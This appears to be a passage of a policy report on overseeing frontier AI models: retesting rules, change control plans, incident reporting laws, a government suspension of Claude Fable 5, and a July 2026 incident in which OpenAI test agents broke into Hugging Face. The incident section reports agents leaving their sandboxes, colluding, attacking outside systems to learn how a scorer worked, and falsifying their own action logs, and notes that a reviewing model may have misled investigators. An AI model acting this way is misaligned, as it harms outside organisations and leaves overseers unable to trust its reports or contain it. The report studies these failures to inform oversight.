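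The European Commission has also set a computing threshold, but only for companies that modify someone else's model. According to its *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields.

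*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the computing threshold at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties. The threshold spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for frontier developers, as intended. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier can remove an open-weight model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties cover only the modification.

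Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer builds on the same large training run, whether before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this guideline, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview would not be a new model, however much better it was.

For the original developer, the Code's trigger is a material change instead. The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a new report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. Changes that can undermine that case include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and new uses of the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the changed version. This is the Code's strongest rule on retesting,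 and it covers most of the changes in the first table.

Its weakness is that the developer decides which changes are material. After the first 20 attempts on The Last Ones, a developer that wanted to avoid a new assessment could have correctly said that the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

The Code also treats serious incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessment, including those that involve a similar model, so a developer may have to reopen its assessment because of a competitor's accident. Advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results are grounds too. These grounds catch dangers that nobody foresaw, but an incident leads to a new test only after something has gone wrong.

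### Approving changes in advance

American regulators of medical software have faced a similar problem for years. A company that sells a program for finding tumours on scans may want to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. Requiring a new application for every retraining would leave patients with outdated software, but if no retraining needed one, the program could gradually become different from the one regulators approved.

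The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. When a company applies for approval, it can include a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the company may then make the planned changes without applying again. The agency's current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

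1. A description of each change that the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes. As the edition that this one replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2024), spells out, it includes pass marks that the company sets before it sees the results.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

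In the tumour example, the description would name the kinds of scanner. The protocol would require test images from several hospitals that the company had not used in training, and set a minimum detection rate. A change not described in the plan, such as using the program to look for strokes, would need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains how to recognise changes that need one.

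The plans can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that staff make by hand. The FDA may require a company to report when a device does not work as intended under its plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an approved device must remain safe and effective after the change, so following the plan is not enough on its own.

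Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use a plan. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". The plans are therefore less proven than their place in the law suggests. Frontier developers would have a stronger reason to use them, since they change their products more often and a full review would cost them more.

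### A change control plan for a frontier model

No authority has yet approved such a plan for a frontier model. The sketch below adapts the FDA's three parts, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Further training with up to 5 percent of the original computing; adjusted filters; tools that only read information |
| Changes that need a new review | A new large training run; removal of a safeguard; tools that act on outside networks; access for new groups of users; publication of the weights |
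| Tests | The approved version and the new one side by side, with safeguards on and off, at a normal and a very high computing budget; some tasks that only the authority holds |
| Limits | Success on hacking and biology tasks no more than 10 percentage points above the approved version; no increase in successful jailbreaks |
| After a failed test | The approved version stays in service while the developer fixes the new one or applies for a full review |
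| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if there is a serious incident |

A description of the intended change offers less protection for AI than in medicine, because training a general model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into computers. The plan therefore has to rely mainly on measured limits. These apply only to what the tests measure, so the plan should also set aside time for testers to explore each new version without a script. The EU Code already expects some open-ended testing in every full assessment.

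A plan should also require the developer to compare every new version with the one the authority approved. If the developer could use the previous version instead, five updates could each add 10 points and raise a model's success rate from 30 to 80 percent without breaking the limit. Similarly, when a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a plan, the FDA requires it to use the older device as it was before any changes under that plan.

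Because the developer would run most of the tests itself, it could keep testing new versions until one passed. Suppose a test wrongly passes an excessively dangerous version 5 percent of the time. If the developer produces 20 such versions and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The plan should therefore require the developer to register every version before testing it and to report every result. The authority could then rerun a random sample of the tests to keep the developer honest, as the rechecks in Gujarat did with auditors.

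In Europe, a developer's report to the AI Office must already describe how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But the AI Office does not approve these plans in advance. If it did, and the plans included numerical limits, they would be close to change control plans rather than forecasts.

### Testing only the differences

Retesting costs less if evaluators examine only what has changed. The EU Code allows this in general, since developers need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid. Its lighter route, which spares a "similarly safe or safer" model an outside evaluation, works by comparison with a reference model. To use it for a given risk, the developer must meet three conditions:

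- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, for instance in the safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

A reference model must have had a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. This rule should stop developers from approving a series of models by comparing each one only with the one before it. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete a full assessment of the newer model. That is generous, since the public would be using the newer model during that time.

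The second condition can be hard to apply. In June 2026, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Mythos 5. On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks built by Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent of runs, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the overall improvement in hacking as modest. If Mythos Preview were the reference model, a developer could call the 7.5-point gain minor, but a sceptic could object that the score had risen by about a quarter in nine weeks.

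Small samples make the lighter route too easy. A developer that ran each version ten times could find no significant difference and conclude that the versions were equally safe, but it would probably get the same result even if the new version succeeded twice as often. The developer should have to show that any increase in the success rate is below a stated limit. If both versions truly succeed 30 percent of the time and the limit is 10 percentage points, an 80 percent chance of demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence requires about 260 runs of each version. Long hacking simulations are too expensive to run that many times, so most of the comparison has to rest on shorter tasks.

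Short tasks suit automation because software can run thousands of them overnight and score the answers, and evaluators can reuse the same set for every version. The AI Security Institute shares an evaluation toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it said it was also publishing parts of the research software behind its own tests. Common tools would let a developer, an authority and an outside evaluator run the same comparison and check one another's results.

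An automated retest has limits too. It can't measure improvement if the approved version already solves nearly everything, as Mythos Preview did with the institute's six longest tasks. Someone still has to read a sample of the records to find cheating. Reusing a test is also risky because a developer that sees the questions may train the next version on them, even by accident. The Code therefore forbids developers to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. It also asks them to keep giving independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that people with new ideas can try tests that the automated set leaves out.

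A bad automated result is a good reason to hold a version back for closer study, but a good result justifies release only when the change is small and the approved version had some margin below the danger level.

### Review time and the pace of release

Epoch AI found that the most capable model at any given time has kept its lead for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day review would take up 61 percent of that period, and a 45-day review 92 percent. Under the longer review, a model could apparently spend nearly all of its time in the lead waiting for approval.

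That overstates the loss if every developer faces the same wait. When all launches move back by 45 days, the gaps between them stay the same, and each model still leads for about seven weeks. The public gets each model 45 days later, which is a real loss, but no developer falls behind a rival under the same rule. A developer would lose its lead if a rival were outside the authority's reach or had a shorter review. This is a reason to publish review times and apply them evenly.

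Updates are a greater problem than first releases. Suppose each of five developers changes its leading model every two weeks, or 26 times a year, and every change needs a 30-day review. The authority would have to complete 3,900 days of review a year. If each team handles one review at a time and works every day of the year, the authority would need 11 teams. Suppose instead that only four changes a year at each developer need a full review, while the other 22 need a two-day comparison with the approved version. The total falls to 820 days, which three teams could manage. This reduction depends on sending the right four changes to full review, so the authority should also pick a few of the others at random for full review.

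Evaluators can shorten the wait further by testing checkpoints during training, when they can find problems while there is still time to fix them. But the released model may differ from the one they tested. The institute's first published results for Mythos Preview apparently came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic released. An authority that relies on early testing should confirm which version the developer is about to release and repeat the most important tests on it.

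## Incident investigation and withdrawal after release

Retesting can show that a model has changed, but some faults appear only when the public uses it. An authority could receive reports of incidents, demand related records, investigate the causes and publish them. It could also order the developer to change the model's safeguards, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it. The European Commission already has several of these powers, but the AI Act does not require it to investigate incidents and publish their causes.

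### What usage data can reveal

A model that fails dangerously in one task in 100,000 will almost certainly pass 1,000 tests. If customers give it a million tasks a day, the records will contain about ten failures a day for an investigator to study.

Users also try things that no tester thought of. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and private evaluators spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June. A report of a way to bypass them still reached the US government within three days of the launch.

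The developer holds nearly all of this evidence because a hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Cloud companies and business customers also keep some records. A victim usually sees only the damage. For example, if a criminal encrypts a hospital's files, the hospital can't tell whether a model wrote the malware, or which model did.

To investigate an incident properly, an authority would need:

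- the exact version of the model, its instructions and the filters in force at the time;
- the full record of the task, including the user's requests and the model's reasoning and actions;
- a way to link accounts that belong to the same person, without necessarily naming that person;
- the number of similar cases and the total number of uses, to work out a failure rate;
- internal messages showing when staff first noticed the problem and what they did about it.

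The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Investigators could start with this information, but they would need more to complete an investigation.

Privacy limits how much more information an authority should get. People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and business secrets, and an authority that could read every conversation would be a surveillance agency. As a compromise, the developer could keep the records and answer the authority's questions about them, such as how many accounts had used a certain jailbreak in the past week. The authority's staff could check a sample on the developer's premises to make sure the developer had searched honestly, and would learn users' identities only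 with a court's permission.

The records also have to exist. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and says the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Even 30 days can be too short. If a developer discovers an incident 20 days after it happened and takes the full 15 days that California allows for reporting it, the authority hears about it on day 35, when the records may be gone. A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to preserve records from the moment they discover an incident.

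Developers can also be sued for sharing too little. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a lawsuit that British Columbia filed over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
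|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
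| Made public | Anonymised yearly report, first due on 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028 | No routine publication |

When each deadline starts matters as much as its length. California's starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, and a developer could spend weeks deciding whether it had. New York's governor first described a deadline that would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In PolicyRisk's summary of the law, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred also starts the deadline, so a slow internal inquiry does not postpone the report.

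The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice, and they start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

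California's law also covers fewer events than its term "critical safety incident" suggests. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The only other events that count are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, a signatory of the European Code would have five days to report it, while a developer in California might not have to report it until the harm that reporting is meant to help prevent had begun.

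The public will learn little under any of these rules. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and its yearly report must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

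Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use it are unclear.

### Separating the search for causes from punishment

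The United States separates aviation regulation from accident investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and can fine airlines or ground their fleets. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made fully independent in 1975, investigates accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

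This separation helps because people disclose more to an investigator who can't punish them. A US programme that collects pilots' reports of near misses offers some evidence. The FAA started it in 1975 but handed it to NASA the next year so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to their own regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The programme has collected about two million reports.

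Independence also lets investigators criticise the regulator. The way the FAA had certified the 737 MAX partly explained the aircraft's crashes. If an AI authority approved a model that later caused a disaster, its own staff would have a reason to blame the user or the developer rather than the approval.

AI investigators would need the developer's help, and they could get it the way aviation investigators do. The Safety Board lets a manufacturer's engineers help gather facts, but it excludes the company's lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. Its way of protecting the privacy of cockpit recordings would also suit chat records. Investigators hear the whole recording, while the public gets only a transcript of the relevant parts.

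An AI investigation would have a large advantage over a crash investigation. If the developer has preserved the model and the records, investigators can rerun the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition each time. But full crash reports often take a year or more, and if an AI investigation took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. So AI investigators would have to publish early findings within weeks, as the Safety Board does with its preliminary reports.

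None of the three reporting systems separates these roles clearly. New York's new office will receive reports, write rules and enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The European AI Office receives reports on behalf of the Commission, which can fine the developer. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but the attorney general may also pass the reports to other officials.

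A developer therefore has reason to worry about the consequences of disclosing an incident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, which the company had disclosed the same month. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

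Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a state can't ignore such conduct just because the company was open about the result. The approach used in aviation would protect the report but still allow the state to punish the conduct. Prosecutors would have to gather their own evidence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

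Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes it. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

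Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company understands the reason to be that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

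The government has described its reasons only in general terms. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked who had made this evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, weak safeguards alone do not explain the order, but outsiders can't confirm this because the department has not published its evaluation.

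Users lost all access to Fable 5, while Anthropic's other models kept working. According to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), published on the Estonian site am.ee, open sessions ended in errors, requests from customers' own software failed, and new sessions moved to another model, such as Opus 4.8. Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost access to it.

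On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

The last question was settled by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address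 security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls.

### Whether withdrawal can replace a gate

The suspension shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off within hours. Anthropic's status notice, copied in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timed at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that is universal time, the notice appeared about three and a half hours after the order. The public had already had access to Fable 5 for about three days, so roughly 95 percent of the exposure came before the order. Earlier detection could therefore have reduced the exposure far more than a faster switch-off.

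The episode does not show whether withdrawal can stop a disaster, because no disaster was under way. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. The order's wording allowed Americans to keep using the model, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would not have stopped an American criminal.

Withdrawal also disrupts users' work more than delay does, because they have already built the model into it, so officials may hesitate to act when the evidence is uncertain. They need milder measures for such cases. Since a repair ended the suspension, the department could instead have ordered Anthropic to block the technique by a fixed date while Fable 5 stayed in service.

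To choose between measures, officials need a way to rank jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On the first criterion, the Amazon finding would score low if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has an interest in that score, so an authority would have to repeat the tests.

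A gate isn't sufficient either, since the American and British governments had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A gate and a power to withdraw a model catch different failures. Withdrawal can replace a gate only when someone is likely to notice the danger before it does serious harm and the developer still controls every copy.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

Even with a hosted model, the order has to reach every company that serves it. Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in all regions, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). But only a few companies served the models, and each could cut off its customers centrally.

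No one can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon finding, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. An American order could make cloud companies in the United States stop serving such a model and make websites remove the files, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

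The developer of an open-weight model sees almost nothing of how people use downloaded copies, so it has no usage data to give an investigator and may never hear of an incident. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she wrote in her memo that if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. Without usage data, investigators would have to start from the victims' computers. If they found out how the attack worked, the authority could still warn other likely targets and help them repair the flaw.

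## Risks that a release gate does not reach

A release gate covers only models that a developer wants to release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and so would not have had to submit for approval.

### The attack on Hugging Face

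OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the filters that protect its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

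*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents on the main message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how the test's automated scorer worked, because they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

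The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed several chances to stop them. OpenAI's own accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
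|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed some of this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert inside the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Set off another alert after causing an outage | Staff took the affected service offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
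| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | Set off an alert while breaking into OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the breach. This is encouraging, although OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind.

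About 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Wijk and colleagues think the public version's filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. A reviewer could therefore have correctly approved Sol for release with its filters on, but the approval would not have affected the copies that ran without filters inside the company.

### What the outside investigators could see

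OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigation mostly covered one week of activity, yet this free use was worth 4 percent of what the American testing centre receives in a year.

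The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents, with their unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had originally planned a single two-day visit, which would have given them only about 285 of the records, less than a quarter. OpenAI did not supply the larger set until the third visit. Each return visit led the investigators to expand and revise their report substantially.

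With this access, the investigators could reconstruct how the agents organised themselves and why they took part. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. In at least 96 of the records, an agent had falsified part of its own action log. The investigators found only small trials, but could not rule out subtler cases. An authority that relies on such logs needs copies that agents cannot alter.

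The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not test what made it behave as it did. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the activity in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model.

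The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In its summaries, Sol often accepted the reviewed agent's own account of its conduct, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

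The numbers of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the investigation did not settle whether something similar could happen again. OpenAI found that one training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and it believes the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents were meant to cooperate. The outside team did not check how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such causes and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

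### When a test harms outsiders

Moving tests from the developer to an outside body would not remove this danger. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The known cases also include tests run by Irregular, a private evaluator. In the UK AI Security Institute's own runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

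A release gate could increase the danger, because it would require more tests of the most capable models with their filters off. If an evaluator carries out the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping the test environment in each run, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

An authority that orders such tests should therefore have containment duties of its own, and the same duties should apply to the evaluators it uses:

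- **Isolation.** The test environment should have no route to the live internet unless the test cannot work without one. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company says it now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models.
- **A trial attack.** Before the test, specialists should use the strongest models available to try to break out. The July agents used flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so a written description of the environment is not enough.
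- **Authority to stop.** Someone who understands the test should watch it live and be able to end every run at once. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and had identified its source, but they let the test continue.
- **Notice and compensation.** The evaluator should quickly warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered, and pay for the damage.

An isolated test may understate what a model could do for an attacker with internet access. Impossible tasks are harder to deal with. Evaluators could remove them from an old test, but in the most realistic hacking tests nobody knows beforehand which tasks are impossible. In those tests, the evaluator could let an agent report that it has found no solution and give it some credit for doing so.

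If a test run by the authority harms someone, a separate body should investigate.

### Checks on training and internal use

Some of the agents' misbehaviour began in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI responded on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards it for success. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

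The guidelines cover three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should check training tasks for loopholes that would reward models for cheating. They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and keep records that agents cannot change. They should also monitor training as it happens and send alerts to a person on call.

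Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the research head or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This rule would not have stopped the test on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert but misjudged it.

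Everyone with a veto works for the developer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the full set of guidelines would be a great improvement but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, which would give an outside inspector many more warnings to examine.

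The September guidelines do not cover what happens when employees start using a model. In November OpenAI described a safety review before each of three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own staff, and release. Its own committees may review or oversee these decisions. OpenAI's legal commitments are narrower, because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets Californian and European rules, applies to models released outside the company but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

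Internal use deserves its own check because employees may give a model access to company systems that no customer's copy could reach. OpenAI has reported misaligned actions by a model already in internal use. Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Mowshowitz describes a September paper, co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that warns that automated AI research may be close and could lead to a loss of human control. A company could gain much of the benefit of a system that automates AI research, and run much of the risk, without releasing it.

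To check these stages, an outsider would have to see:

- the plan for each large training run, including the tasks, the graders and the tools that agents can use;
- the results of attacks on the sandboxes, and how the developer repaired the weaknesses;
- the log of alerts, with the reason for every decision to continue;
- the permissions that each internal model has, and any later changes to them;
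- saved versions of the model, which the outsider could test independently.

The log would have been the most useful in this case, because an inspector who read it on 27 June would have had two weeks to object before the break-in. Access to the finished model alone would not have revealed the alert.

This oversight would be expensive. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each developer at all hours takes about ten people, with shifts and holidays. Five developers would therefore need 50 inspectors. If each inspector costs an assumed $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total is $20 million a year, twice the American centre's present budget. An authority could save money by working office hours and receiving urgent alerts automatically, but it would still need staff who could tell a serious alert from a false one.

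Pauses also cost developers money. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that more capable models make internal development and testing riskier. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. If a two-week pause left idle 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, the direct loss would be about $67 million. The real loss could be smaller, because a developer can often use the chips for other work, or larger if a competitor gained ground.

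An authority could not approve every training run without slowing research a great deal. It would be more practical to let it approve the developer's sandboxes and monitoring, inspect runs at random, and pause a run when necessary. Even this would require access that developers now give only to those they invite.

### Open weights, foreign developers and small companies

A release gate can cover the first publication of an open-weight model by a company within its jurisdiction, but not a model that is already public or one that a developer publishes from a country without a similar rule.

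How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and measures general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be different. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

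Suppose an open-weight model would normally come out 90 days after a closed one, and a gate delays the closed model by 45 days. If the open-weight developer keeps to its schedule, the public gets the closed model only 45 days before the open one. Hospitals and banks would then have half as long to use the closed model to find and fix their weaknesses, unless the authority gave them access during the review. If the open-weight developer learns by studying the closed model's answers, the gate delays the open-weight model too, and defenders lose less time.

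Evaluators can test, fine-tune and study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after it is published. By then, a bad result can no longer prevent its release.

An American gate would not bind a company that only publishes model weights abroad, and that company's own government may not test for the same dangers. China's filing system, for example, has no pass marks for hacking or biological abilities, so a Chinese developer could publish the weights of a model that no government has tested for either. To close this gap, governments would have to agree on common tests and on who may see the results.

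Small developers can fall outside a gate even in the country that runs it. A small group that removes the refusals from an open-weight model would be far below the size threshold in the FRONTIER Act. So would a start-up that built a dangerous model from scratch, which may become possible as training costs fall.

A lower threshold would cover more developers but also thousands of harmless projects. Some protections can work without identifying the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence whichever model the customer used to design it, and once a software flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it.

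### What no test of one model settles

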